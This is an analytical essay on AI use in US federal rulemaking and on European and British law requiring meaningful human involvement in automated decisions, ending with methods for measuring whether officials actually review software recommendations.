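The best-documented use of AI in US rulemaking is sorting public comments, which agencies have done for years. Lee (2026), in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses generative AI to judge whether a commenter supports or opposes a proposal. *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, by Ascher and Lewis, reports that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has announced plans to sort comments with AI under human supervision. There is less evidence that agencies have used AI to write rules.

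| Agency | Reported use | Evidence | Particular rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transportation | Drafting rules with Gemini | Staff and meeting notes, in ProPublica | One unidentified aviation rule |
| Transportation | Sorting comments and detecting their sentiment | The department's AI plans, in Lee | None named |
| HUD | Recommending deletions and drafting repeals with SweetREX | Instructions and slides that HUD released | None named |
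| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Writing all its repeals with SweetREX | A report repeated by Goodwin and Salem | None named |
| CDC | Judging whether comments support a proposal | Lee | None named |
| EPA | Sorting comments | The agency's statement, in Ascher and Lewis | None named |

It is unclear whether any HUD rule resulted from SweetREX. HUD's public list of its AI uses does not mention the tool, and the department did not answer when FedScoop asked whether it had deployed SweetREX. A source familiar with the released documents said the Federal Register, where agencies publish their rules, would not show this either.

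### Dooling's argument

Bridget Dooling, a professor of administrative law at Ohio State University, based a legal argument on this uncertainty in a paper posted in September 2026. The abstract is in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026).

Anyone who wants to challenge a rule because the agency misused AI must first know that the agency used AI to write it. Agencies do not acknowledge this for specific rules, and readers cannot tell from the text, because a preamble written by a model can read like one written by a lawyer. The challenger therefore has no evidence to show a judge, and the presumption of regularity lets the court assume that the agency wrote the rule in the normal way.

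The public has never known which employees drafted a rule, or whether an outside interest supplied some of the wording. Dooling thinks this secrecy may have been acceptable while people could reasonably assume that agencies controlled the writing. She accepts that AI can legitimately help, but says "policy decisions are human terrain". She worries that the Administrative Procedure Act may not ensure that humans make them "if AI-written preambles can hide in plain sight".

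The more accurate an AI-drafted rule is, the harder it is to learn how the agency produced it. A careless draft might cite a study that does not exist, and an opponent who looked it up would notice. But that opponent could win by pointing to the false citation, without proving that AI produced it. A 2022 statute requires agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses, but a challenger could not tell from an entry for a drafting tool which rules the agency had used it to draft.

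Dooling goes too far in saying that AI "completely" undermines the assumption of agency control, because a lawyer who thoroughly rewrites a model's draft still controls the text. She needs only the narrower claim that outsiders cannot distinguish that lawyer from one who changed nothing.

### Contractors who write rules

Dooling had studied a similar problem in 2022, when she and Rachel Potter, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, examined how agencies hire private contractors to help with rulemaking. The contractors' work ranged from research and handling comments to drafting the rules. Readers of a finished rule often could not tell what a contractor had done. Federal contracting rules have long reserved decisions about the content of regulations for government employees, but this limit is hard to enforce when an official accepts a draft that a contractor wrote.

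Officials had also stopped reading every comment long before language models existed. Cary Coglianese, who studies regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, recalls in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* that contractors would "literally photocopy comments, clip them out and sort them". Officials who worked from those piles relied on the contractors' judgement about what mattered.

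The secrecy predates AI, but AI removes some of the limits on it. Hiring a contractor costs money and leaves a contract, invoices, and usually someone who remembers the work. A staff lawyer with access to Gemini can do the same work without any of these. The contractor's employees also had to read each comment to sort it, but when a model does the sorting, perhaps nobody has read the comments.

### One rule, approved the same day

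Dooling's information gap matters only if courts should consider more than the finished text. A hypothetical case helps compare views on whether they should. A statute tells the Transportation Department to set "appropriate" safety standards for buses. Operators must currently inspect emergency exits every 90 days. The department proposes annual inspections instead and receives 3,000 comments.

One morning after the comment period closes, a staff lawyer gives a model the proposal, the comments and the supporting studies. By noon it has produced a 70-page preamble that describes the studies correctly, answers the main objections and states that the department carefully considered every comment. The official with authority to issue the rule approves it at four o'clock.

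The official may have followed the comments for weeks, settled on annual inspections and told the lawyer why, so that the model only wrote up the decision. Or the lawyer may have asked the model which interval was best, and the official may have approved its answer after reading a summary. The published rule could be identical in both cases.

A court could ignore how a rule was drafted and ask only whether the reasons given for it are sound, much as Canadian judges do with visa refusals prepared with Chinook. The bus rule would then survive whether the official or the model had chosen the interval. That result is defensible because passengers are equally safe either way, bus operators get a proper explanation, and the rule would still have failed if the preamble had ignored a study of exits that jammed.

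But several inspection intervals might be reasonable, and the same model could probably have written 70 sound pages in favour of 180 days, or of keeping the 90-day rule. If so, readers can learn little from the quality of the preamble about why the department chose a year, or whether anyone there chose it. Staff who wrote a preamble by hand also had months to discover that the case for their plan was weaker than they had thought. They lose that opportunity when a model drafts it in a day.

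The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* raises another objection to judging only the reasons. It argues that courts check an agency's procedures instead of its real motives because human decision-makers are unavoidable, whereas agencies can avoid using AI. Agency staff also swear an oath, and whistleblower laws protect them if they speak up. These safeguards would still apply in the bus case, because the official who approved the rule is under oath and the lawyer could report what happened.

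Ascher and Lewis, of the legal group Governing for Impact, would require more from the department. They read the statute's demand for "consideration" to mean that people must actually deliberate, so an official who rubber-stamps a model's choice breaks the law however good the preamble is. They also cite an appeals court's warning that relying on "severely skewed staff summaries" may breach the duty to consider comments. On this view, which fits the words of the statute best, the bus rule is lawful if the official had already weighed the objections, and probably unlawful if the model made the choice.

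They add that an agency must explain how it chose the model, what it asked and how it checked the answers, a duty they take from cases about mathematical models. The comparison is only partly convincing for a preamble, because an official can check a paragraph against the study it describes but can't check a forecast whose method is secret. It works better for the 3,000 comments, since nobody is likely to reread them all to find what the model left out. Whoever writes the sorting instructions can also shape the result. At the panel where Coglianese spoke, Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights warned that officials could tell a system to ignore every comment that mentions race.

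Ascher and Lewis describe their standards as provisional and say that greater human involvement would change the analysis. They also quote DOGE's former general counsel, who wrote that human lawyers and policy experts still have "substantial work" to do after using AI. Their bigger difficulty is proof, because the public file on the bus rule would contain the proposal, comments, studies and final text but would not show when the lawyer opened the model. The mental-process rule would normally prevent challengers from questioning the official.

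In *Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI*, Orbea and Froude of Democracy Forward suggest a test that depends less on anyone's state of mind. Courts would look harder at a rule if Congress left the agency a wide choice, if AI drafted or analysed the substance, or if the subject affects rights or safety. Using AI to find a document or summarise the record would attract less scrutiny.

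The bus rule would get the strictest review on all three counts even if the official had made the choice weeks earlier and used the model only to write the prose, which seems too harsh. Orbea and Froude want the court to examine the model itself and, if necessary, reject its use, but a model's design cannot show whether the official had already decided. They also argue that AI cannot at present consider evidence and give reasons. That is hard to maintain in late 2026, and they don't need to, because Congress gave the choice to the department and even a model that reasons well has no authority to make it.

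Their approach has the advantage that an agency could supply most of the necessary facts in a paragraph stating where it used AI and for what. Without that paragraph, a court would have no reason to apply either their test or Ascher and Lewis's standards, and would review the bus rule on its published reasons alone.

### Requests for prompts and drafts

The lawyer's prompt would be strong evidence of who chose annual inspections, because it could show whether the lawyer asked the model to explain a decision the official had made or to make one. But courts usually leave drafts and internal advice out of the administrative record, so people have tried to get such material under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA).

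Student Defense, a non-profit, sued the Education Department in October 2025 to obtain its policies, contracts and communications about AI at every stage of rulemaking. According to the complaint, *National Student Legal Defense Network v. U.S. Department of Education* (2025), the department had produced nothing in the two months since Student Defense requested them.

Democracy Forward sued four agencies over the use of AI in removing regulations. One of its requests, sent to the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) in June 2025, asked for the AI inputs and outputs on Schedule F, a plan to weaken job protections for some federal employees. OPM acknowledged this request the day it arrived but sent nothing more before the lawsuit. In its January 2026 reply to the suit (OPM, *Democracy Forward Foundation v. U.S. Office of Personnel Management*, 2026), the government denied breaking the law but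 admitted that the agencies had not ruled on the requests when the suit began. It is unclear from the reply whether OPM used AI on the plan.

In July 2026 Lauren Harper, of the Freedom of the Press Foundation, reported that HUD had withheld more than 100 records about how DOGE's team used AI to find regulations to change or eliminate. HUD claimed that prompts and "deliberative AI input" fall under an exemption that protects frank discussion before an agency decides. Harper knew of no precedent for this claim, and no court appears to have ruled on it.

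The exemption claim makes some sense for an individual prompt, because an official who asks a model whether annual inspections would be defensible is thinking aloud, as in a note to a colleague. It makes less sense for the model's answers, because publicity cannot make software less candid. The claim is weakest for standing instructions. DOGE advertised more than 8,000 words of them for SweetREX on a slide, part of which HUD marked as exempt. Instructions that apply to every section of a department's regulations look more like a policy than a discussion, and courts have long refused to let agencies use this exemption to hide the rules they work by.

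### Disclosure in the rule itself

Fewer people would need to sue for records if agencies disclosed their use of AI when they published a rule. Ascher had already pressed for this in July 2025 in *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*. That autumn, environmental groups asked the EPA for a "detailed disclosure" of any AI it had used in a proposal to undo its endangerment finding, which underlies its limits on greenhouse gases from vehicles. They argued that not disclosing it would violate procedural requirements and remove a safeguard against error, according to Inside EPA's *Environmentalists Press EPA To Disclose AI Use In Vehicle, GHG Rollbacks* (2025).

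Asking about drafting during the comment period is sensible, because an agency has to answer significant comments. But the agency may decide that the question is not significant, or refer to a general statement about AI like the one the EPA had posted before the groups wrote. The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on procedure, has encouraged openness but not insisted on it, suggesting in a passage quoted by Public Citizen that agencies "might prioritize transparency".

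Goodwin and Salem see the way the government buys AI as an obstacle. Agencies mostly use a fast procedure for commercial goods, which gives them roughly the same terms as any other customer, so they cannot easily demand training data or audit logs. Goodwin and Salem propose that agencies negotiate individual contracts for AI that supports rulemaking. Such contracts would help a court find out whether a model had absorbed bias from its training data. They would help less in showing who decided on the bus rule, since the lawyer's prompt and the first draft are the department's own documents.

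Dooling is sceptical of promises that a person will stay involved. In a post on Notice & Comment, she called a "human in the loop" an "impoverished way to think about what agencies owe the public". A standard statement in every preamble that a model helped with drafting and staff reviewed the result would deserve the same criticism. The Canadian immigration department's letter to Kémy Adé included a similar assurance, yet it described a job she had never done. For the bus rule, a dated note in which the official chose annual inspections and gave the main reason, written before the lawyer opened the model, would be much better evidence and would take the official a few minutes.

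## European tests of meaningful human involvement

The US Administrative Procedure Act does not mention software, so lawyers who object to AI-written rules have to argue from its general duty to consider comments. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, directly restricts decisions about individuals that rest "solely" on automated processing. An office that wants to avoid the restriction has to say that a person took part, so courts and regulators have had to work out how much that person must do.

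### Article 22 and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's introductory text gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The rule covers profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance by predicting how well they will work.

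An organisation may still fully automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a law authorises it and sets safeguards. A government office will usually need such a law. The safeguards must at least let the person ask for human intervention, respond, and challenge the decision.

If "solely" were read literally, an office could avoid the rule by having an employee click "confirm" after every computer refusal. In guidelines finalised in 2018, the EU's data-protection regulators said that an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. Under the guidelines, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies the computer's result without influencing it does not count. But the guidelines do not bind judges,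 and the EU's highest court did not interpret Article 22 until December 2023.

### The SCHUFA ruling

A lender in Germany refused a loan to a woman, known in the case as OQ, after the private credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and erase some of it. SCHUFA gave her her credit score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. The data-protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She went to court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

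In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA*, the CJEU set out three conditions for Article 22 to apply. There must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The court held that a credit score could itself meet all three. It read "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay a loan, and the credit agency SCHUFA generated that probability automatically. The score had a significant effect because lenders drew "strongly" on it. According to the Wiesbaden court, banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the applicant's score was too low.

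The judges therefore did not have to examine what anyone at the bank had done. They treated the score as the automated decision, so "solely" applied to the scoring and not the later refusal. They did this partly because, if only the refusal counted, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not, since it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The court did not discuss human signatures, but its reasoning also applies to them. If the score is already the decision, a person's later approval does not take the case outside Article 22, at least if that person relies strongly on the score.

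It is hard to tell when a decision-maker relies strongly on a score. The CJEU set no threshold, and it took the "almost all cases" finding from the Wiesbaden court. A close match between low scores and refusals does not prove that the scores caused the refusals, because a careful loan officer who read about applicants' unpaid debts would often refuse the same people. In New York, ICE officers detained almost everyone while their software could not recommend release, but they may have been following their own office's policy. Cases in which the score conflicts with the rest of the file would be better evidence.

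Courts can nevertheless apply the test to ordinary business records. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026) describes a later credit dispute in which a lower court asked only whether the score was decisive for the contract. The lower court found that the score was a decisive factor in how the company dealt with the customer.

### The Austrian jobseeker score

Austria's Public Employment Service (AMS) advises jobseekers and decides who gets training and other support. In 2016 it began developing the Labour Market Opportunities Assistance System (AMAS), software to estimate jobseekers' chances of finding work. According to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof's *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), a statistical model calculated how likely someone was to be employed for a certain number of days within a certain period. The model used ten kinds of data, including age group, gender,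 education, health impairments, care duties and the local job market.

The result put each jobseeker into one of three groups. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* describes what each group could expect.

| Estimated chances | Support |
|---|---|
| High | Quick placement in a job |
| Medium | Intensive support, with access to every service |
| Low | 90–95% of support measures, but no expensive specialised training |

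Someone in the wrong group could therefore miss out on a training place. The model did not include motivation, addiction, debts or housing. The highest of its three education levels was a high-school diploma, so a university degree apparently did not count.

Advisers were supposed to correct for these gaps. They had to discuss the estimate with the jobseeker in an interview, record any disagreement, and make the final choice of group. They could also change the software's figure. The AMS began a pilot in late 2018 and planned to make the software compulsory for advisers from 1 January 2021.

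### The ban and the first two rulings

In August 2020 Austria's data-protection authority banned the system, effective on its planned starting date, unless the AMS had a suitable legal basis by then. The authority accepted that the AMS's internal guidelines gave advisers the final say, but it thought the guidelines did not bind the AMS and that outsiders could not check compliance with them. It also could not rule out that an adviser would sometimes rely on the score alone.

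The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban that December. It read Article 22 as covering only decisions made without any human intervention, and under the guidelines, advisers made the decisions. The authority had warned that shorter appointments would lead advisers to adopt the score routinely. The court answered that the case did not cover whether the AMS prevented this.

That answer made the guidelines nearly conclusive. An office could have satisfied Article 22 by writing that a person decides, regardless of what happened in its interviews. In Morgan I, the US Supreme Court had refused to let the Secretary of Agriculture prove that he had considered the matter carefully merely by saying so.

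The Supreme Administrative Court waited for the SCHUFA ruling and overturned the lower court's decision two weeks later. The judges agreed that existing law let the AMS use the data, including health data, to assess people's job prospects. That left Article 22 as the main dispute. They wrote that the adviser's final say did not settle it, because the lender in SCHUFA had also had the final say. The separation between the score and the adviser's decision might be purely formal. Training and guidelines could help show that advisers did not rely exclusively on the score, but the score might still be decisive.

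This test is stricter than the regulators' guidelines. Article 22 could apply even if an adviser interviewed someone for half an hour and thought seriously about the case, as long as the score normally determined the person's group. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof sent the case back without deciding whether the score did so, because nobody had established which other factors advisers considered, how much those counted, or what procedure advisers were meant to follow when using the score.

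The lower court also had to look for a legal basis in case the score proved decisive. The judges saw nothing in the employment service's statute that authorised automated decisions of this kind.

### The 2025 ruling

On 1 September 2025, after reconsidering the facts, the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for the AMS. According to PPC Land, the court found the advisers' role "not merely formal, but rather substantive in nature". Advisers always interviewed the jobseeker first, and had to depart from the score when their own assessment differed. The software could not later overwrite a correction. Advisers could read an explanation of each classification, and each regional office had a specialist to check doubtful results.

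The AMS also monitored how often advisers changed the score, so that managers could step in if an adviser routinely accepted it. This was probably the most useful safeguard, because it could show what advisers did and not only what they were told to do. But the court's reported reasons rely on the fact that monitoring existed, and give no figure for how often advisers in the pilot had changed a score. The authority had cited expert reports that people tend to adopt a computer's recommendation, but the court thought the training and controls were enough to prevent this.

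The findings are good evidence that an adviser could disagree with the software, but weaker evidence on whether the score was decisive in practice, which is what the Supreme Administrative Court had asked. An adviser who is fully able to change scores may still keep 99 out of 100. The compulsory version never ran, however, so the court had to judge the system mostly by its plans.

Better evidence may no longer exist. In VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, an Austrian press agency report, AMS head Johannes Kopf said the AMS had to delete its data and everything it had developed for the system in autumn 2020. He put the lost investment at about €2.5 million and said the AMS would not revive the project. The tool therefore no longer existed when the court ruled, although Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) says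 the ruling supports its "continued use". The court did not allow an ordinary appeal. The authority could still seek an extraordinary one, but it is unclear whether it did.

### The British definition

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but Parliament replaced Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new rules, which took effect in February 2026, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying that definition must consider, among other things, how far the decision depended on profiling.

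The British definition rules out a token click, but it is probably easier to satisfy than the Austrian test of 2023. If an adviser interviewed every jobseeker properly but almost always kept the group the software assigned, a British employment office could cite the interviews as meaningful involvement. The Austrian judges would still have asked whether the score was decisive. British courts may take SCHUFA into account but do not have to follow it.

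The Act also means that Britain now generally allows decisions made by a computer alone, which the EU prohibits unless an exception applies. Tighter limits apply to the use of sensitive data, such as health records. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A British office therefore has less to lose by admitting that a computer decided, which may encourage more accurate descriptions of what staff do. But an office can still avoid providing these safeguards by claiming meaningful human involvement.

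Ministers can also make regulations specifying when human involvement counts as meaningful. They could set a demanding standard or declare that a brief check is enough. Such a declaration would work rather like an Australian deeming provision, because the law would treat a person as meaningfully involved whether or not they were.

The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, set a fairly demanding standard in guidance on AI written before the Act. The regulator expects reviewers to weigh the system's recommendation, consider factors it left out, and have the authority to reject it. It also advises organisations to track how often reviewers accept or reject the output, and why. If reviewers routinely agree with the output and cannot show that they really assessed it, their decisions may count as solely automated.

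### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates how companies build AI systems and how organisations use them. Article 14 requires the makers of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a result, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with enough competence, training and authority.

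High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to assess whether someone qualifies for essential benefits. The duty was to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has been postponing it, and it is now expected to apply to these systems from 2 December 2027. The Act may not cover older software. Conticelli, in *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals*, doubts whether it would easily cover a benefits platform that only applies fixed rules, and the Austrian jobseeker score used regression, a long-established statistical method.

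Article 14 mainly concerns what overseers are able to do. A jobseeker scoring system with clear instructions and a working override button might comply even if no adviser ever pressed the button. Article 22 would still apply to the resulting decisions, so an office could meet the design duty in Article 14 and still lose under Article 22 because its advisers were not really involved.

The Act's record-keeping rules may be more useful to a challenger. High-risk systems must log events automatically, and the organisations using them must generally keep the logs for at least six months. A log could show that an official opened a result at 10:02 and accepted it at 10:03, but not what the official read elsewhere.

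### Limits based on the kind of judgement

German and Finnish legislators have also limited full automation by type of decision. Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has let an authority issue a decision entirely by computer only if another legal provision permits it and the decision leaves no discretion over the outcome and no room for evaluative judgement. Separate rules for tax and social-security offices allow full automation when nothing in the case calls for an official's attention.

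Under a 2023 amendment to Finland's Administrative Procedure Act, an authority may decide a matter automatically if nothing in it needs case-by-case judgement, or if an official has already assessed everything that does. The person affected must normally be able to ask for a review, which must not be decided automatically.

Conticelli reports similar limits in Catalonia and Andalusia, which allow full automation only for decisions without discretion, and says that Estonia does much the same in practice. Austria has no such general rule. Zußner (2026), in *Austria*, finds no general definition of an automated decision in Austrian law, which helps explain why the dispute over the jobseeker score depended on data protection.

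In the unlawful Australian welfare cancellations, an officer judged only the jobseeker's excuse, and the computer then cancelled the payment. The Finnish rule would have barred the computer from doing this, because an amendment had made cancellation a matter of individual judgement too.

Germany's section 35a would have been less help, because the officer's finding meant the process was not fully automated. A German court could still have set the cancellations aside under another rule, that a decision is unlawful if the authority overlooks that it has discretion.

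Even the Finnish rule depends on the authority recognising in advance where judgement is needed. The Australian department misread its statute, believing that the amendment had changed nothing. A Finnish authority that made the same mistake could have approved the same automated step.

A decision can be unsafe to automate even if it involves no discretion. Conticelli discusses a hypothetical case, based on a real Dutch one, in which a restaurant owner applies online for a pandemic bonus. The platform displays a page saying she is ineligible, gives no reason, and does not let her correct the form. Even if the criteria leave nothing to judgement, she cannot find out whether she lost the money because of a typing mistake.

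### Who has to prove involvement

Under the GDPR, the organisation responsible for the processing must prove that it complies with the regulation's basic principles, including lawfulness. The CJEU repeated this in SCHUFA. An employment service that relies on its advisers' involvement should therefore have to show that the involvement is real, whereas the presumption of regularity would put the burden of proof on the jobseeker.

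How much documentation helps depends on what it records. Under the EU regulators' guidelines, organisations should record how far people take part in a decision, and at what stage, when they assess the risks to personal data. Such a record mostly describes the intended procedure. Following the British advice to track acceptances and rejections creates evidence of what reviewers have done, which is harder to produce without any real reviewing.

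The Austrian court in 2025 seems to have accepted the first kind. It said there were "no indications" that advisers would treat the score as decisive despite their instructions. A court that takes the duty to demonstrate compliance seriously should ask for positive evidence that advisers would not do so. But before a system is in general use, guidelines and training may be the only evidence available, and a ban would prevent anyone from collecting more. A sensible compromise would have been to allow the system for a limited time and require the AMS to report its correction figures.

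The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. An office can deny that this right applies by saying that a human decided. The jobseeker may then need the information to show that the adviser only followed the score, but cannot get it without first showing that the decision was automated. Challengers in the United States face much the same problem when they must show irregularity to obtain the documents that would prove it.

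The Austrian authority did not face this obstacle because it opened its review on its own initiative, before the system became compulsory. The AMS gave it detailed documents without any jobseeker having to prove anything. The CJEU has also described Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if the person affected does not invoke it.

### Whether a breach makes the decision invalid

One objection is that these rules protect people whose data an organisation uses and were not written to decide whether a government act is valid. OQ wanted information and the erasure of data, not an order for the bank to lend her money. The Austrian authority banned a method of processing but did not overturn any jobseeker's classification. The official headnotes to the 2023 judgment, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof's *RS Vwgh 2023/12/21 Ro 2021/04/0010* (2023), treat the conduct in question as private-law activity,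 so there was arguably no official act to overturn.

The objection is right about the remedies. A regulator can stop the processing or impose a fine, and a person can claim compensation for damage. But whether a benefit refusal is void because a computer alone produced it depends on national administrative law, not Article 22. A court could reasonably set the refusal aside on the ground that an agency has no power to decide in a way that the GDPR prohibits. It could also find a breach and still uphold the refusal because any official would have reached the same result. The German and Finnish rules are less open to the objection because they are part of the law on administrative decisions, so a breach bears directly on whether a decision is lawful.

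The rules also miss some cases in which it is doubtful that an official actually decided. Article 22 would not have helped the men whose visas Peter Dutton cancelled after at most 43 minutes with their papers, because people had prepared those papers. It would not cover a bus-safety regulation drafted by a model either, because that is not a decision about an individual.

For decisions under Article 22, stopping the system may matter more than overturning one result. The Austrian ban kept the score from becoming compulsory for every adviser nationwide, whereas a successful appeal by one jobseeker might only have moved that person to another group.

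## What timing, override rates and planted errors can prove

The Austrian court cited no figures for how often advisers had changed the software's score. The judges would have had to interpret any such figures, because a 1% override rate could come from an adviser who never looks at a file or from one who checks every file and finds the software nearly always right.

An agency can record how long a reviewer spent on a file, which documents they opened, how often they overrode the software, and what reasons they gave. Most of this evidence builds up during ordinary work. An agency can also plant errors to see whether the reviewer catches them.

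### Time, documents and reasons

Timing is most useful for proving that something did not happen. If a file contains 60 pages of evidence and the official had it for two minutes, the official did not read it all. The Australian judges in Carrascalao reasoned this way about a minister who had at most 43 minutes for about 700 pages. A file that stays open for an hour is only weak evidence that the official read it, because the official may have been doing something else.

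Short review times also need careful interpretation, because the official may have read the documents on paper the day before, and many cases are easy. If an application lacks a compulsory form, for example, 30 seconds may be enough to refuse it properly.

Comparing many cases avoids some of these problems. A careful official should usually spend longer on a 200-page file than on a two-page one, and longer when the documents conflict with the software's recommendation. An official who spends 40 seconds on every case is probably not reading the long files.

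Records of which documents an official opened have a similar limit, because an official can open a report without reading it. But if an applicant relies on a medical report and the records show that nobody opened it, the official probably didn't consider it, unless a paper copy was available.

Written reasons can be better evidence, since they may contain something the official could only have found in the file. If the software's summary leaves out an employer's letter but the official's reasons discuss it, the official or someone helping must have used more than the summary. This is weaker evidence that anyone read the letter if a language model could have written the reasons from the whole file.

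### Ten overrides in a thousand cases

A high rate of agreement with a tool does not by itself show that an official is rubber-stamping its recommendations. Suppose an official reviews 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and overrides 10. The official has agreed with the tool 99% of the time and let at least 40 errors through. A perfect reviewer would have overridden only the 50 errors and still agreed 95% of the time.

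| Reviewer | Overrides | Errors caught | Errors passed | Correct results changed | Agreement with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reviewer | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 95% |
| The official | 10 | 10 | 40 | 0 | 99% |
| Someone overriding 50 cases at random | 50 | 2 or 3 on average | 47 or 48 | 47 or 48 | 95% |
| Someone approving everything | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 100% |

The perfect reviewer and the person choosing at random have the same override rate, even though the first corrects every error and the second mostly overrides correct results. To interpret the rate, an agency also needs to know how often the tool is wrong and how many of the overrides were right. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) makes a similar point about experiments, in which researchers have to measure people's responses to good and bad advice separately.

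An official's override rate can also fall because the tool has improved. If engineers cut the tool's error rate from 5% to 0.5%, a perfect reviewer's override rate falls from 5% to 0.5% too. The override rate is most informative when it is zero. If independent checks have found that a tool errs in about 5% of cases, an official who approves 1,000 in a row has almost certainly approved dozens of errors.

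Overrides do not always improve decisions. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (Kazim and Tomlinson, 2023) describes Alex Albright's study of bail in Kentucky, where judges received a recommendation based on a risk score. Judges were more likely to override the recommendation and impose harsher conditions when the defendant was Black than when a similar defendant was white. The judges were not rubber-stamping the software, but their overrides did little to safeguard defendants.

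Agreement with a wrong recommendation does not always mean that the official deferred to it, either. The experiment in *From Text to Trust* (2025) included people who never saw the AI's recommendations, and the researchers counted how often their answers matched its mistakes. Without that baseline, the researchers would have blamed the AI for errors that people would have made on their own.

An agency could use the same idea by asking officials to decide a sample of cases before they see the tool's answer, and recording whether they change their minds afterwards. For numerical judgements, researchers calculate a "weight of advice", which is how far a person moves towards the advice divided by the gap between their first answer and the advice. An official who first rates a risk at 40, sees the tool's rating of 80 and settles on 70 has moved 30 points out of 40, a weight of 0.75. If the weight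 is just as high when the tool is wrong, the official probably isn't checking. The drawback is that the official has to consider each sampled case twice.

### Overrides in Polish job centres

Poland's former system for profiling unemployed people had an override rate close to the one in the example. From 2014, job centres used software to place each person in one of three profiles, which determined what help the person could apply for. The software calculated a score from multiple-choice questions, including one on the main obstacle to finding work that had 22 possible answers. HIIG, a German research institute, reported that 2% of unemployed people were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third.

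Clerks could accept or reject the system's result. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, early statistics indicated that they overrode it in just under 1 in 100 cases. The government later decided to scrap the system.

The low override rate does not by itself prove that clerks were rubber-stamping, since the software may have put most people in the profile a clerk would have chosen. AlgorithmWatch reported stronger evidence, finding that clerks mostly lacked the time to consider results in detail and feared repercussions from their supervisors. Either would lead a clerk to accept a profile that seemed wrong. The labour ministry's aims also conflicted, because it wanted its staff to have the final say but also wanted more standardised decisions.

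The override rate may also have missed some of the clerks' judgement. If clerks chose among the fixed answers themselves, they could have steered the software towards the profile they preferred and then had nothing to override. Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital-rights group, studied the system using statistics from 100 labour offices and interviews with officials and unemployed people. Interviews are a good way to find such workarounds, though clerks may not admit to all of them.

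Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska write in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that profiling deprived unemployed people of a right of appeal while excluding many of them from support. Appeals might have supplied the missing error rate, at least for the people who appealed.

### Errors inserted as a test

When an agency plants errors, it knows how many mistakes there are for the official to find, which it cannot know from ordinary cases. Airport security services already use this method, projecting images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens. A benefits office could add files in which the tool's recommendation contradicts the evidence and count how many the official corrects.

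Suppose the official in the earlier example catches 20 of 100 planted errors. The catch rate is 20%, with a 95% interval of about 13% to 29%. An official with a true catch rate anywhere in that range could reasonably have caught 20 by chance. At those rates, the official would probably catch between 7 and 14 of the tool's 50 real errors and pass the rest. This is much firmer evidence of weak review than the 99% agreement rate, because even at the top of the range the official would miss most of the errors.

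A smaller test would prove less. If the official caught 2 of 10 planted errors, the rate would again be 20%, but the interval would run from about 6% to 51%. The agency couldn't tell whether the official misses nearly all errors or catches half of them.

An agency can also use the catch rate to estimate how often the tool is wrong. If later checks confirm that all 10 of the official's overrides were right, and the official catches about a fifth of errors, the tool probably made around 50 errors. Allowing for the uncertainty in the catch rate gives a range of roughly 35 to 75. This calculation works only if planted errors are about as hard to notice as real ones.

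To find out whether officials are really deciding, an agency should mainly plant errors that anyone who read the file would notice. In Canada, Kémy Adé's refusal letter described a job she had never done. An official who approved a planted error like that almost certainly had not compared the text with the application. But an official could read a whole file and still miss a misapplied exception in the benefit rules, which would be evidence of poor training rather than rubber-stamping. The agency also has to include correct recommendations, because an official who rejects everything will catch every planted error.

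A low catch rate for planted errors would be stronger evidence against an agency's general assurance that its staff check every recommendation than against any one decision. It cannot prove that the official ignored a particular applicant, because someone who misses 80% of planted errors may still have read that applicant's file closely.

A planted error also needs a safeguard, since a missed one could deprive a real person of a benefit. The agency can use invented files or block the test decisions before they take effect. None of the agencies in the cases described so far appears to have published results from such a test.

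### Experiments on automation bias

Critics of human review often argue that a reviewer adds little because people defer to computers. Much of the older research supports them. A 2012 review of 74 papers, which Kazim and Tomlinson cite, found this deference fairly consistently across different kinds of work. But the research came from fields such as aviation and healthcare, and hardly any of it concerned government offices.

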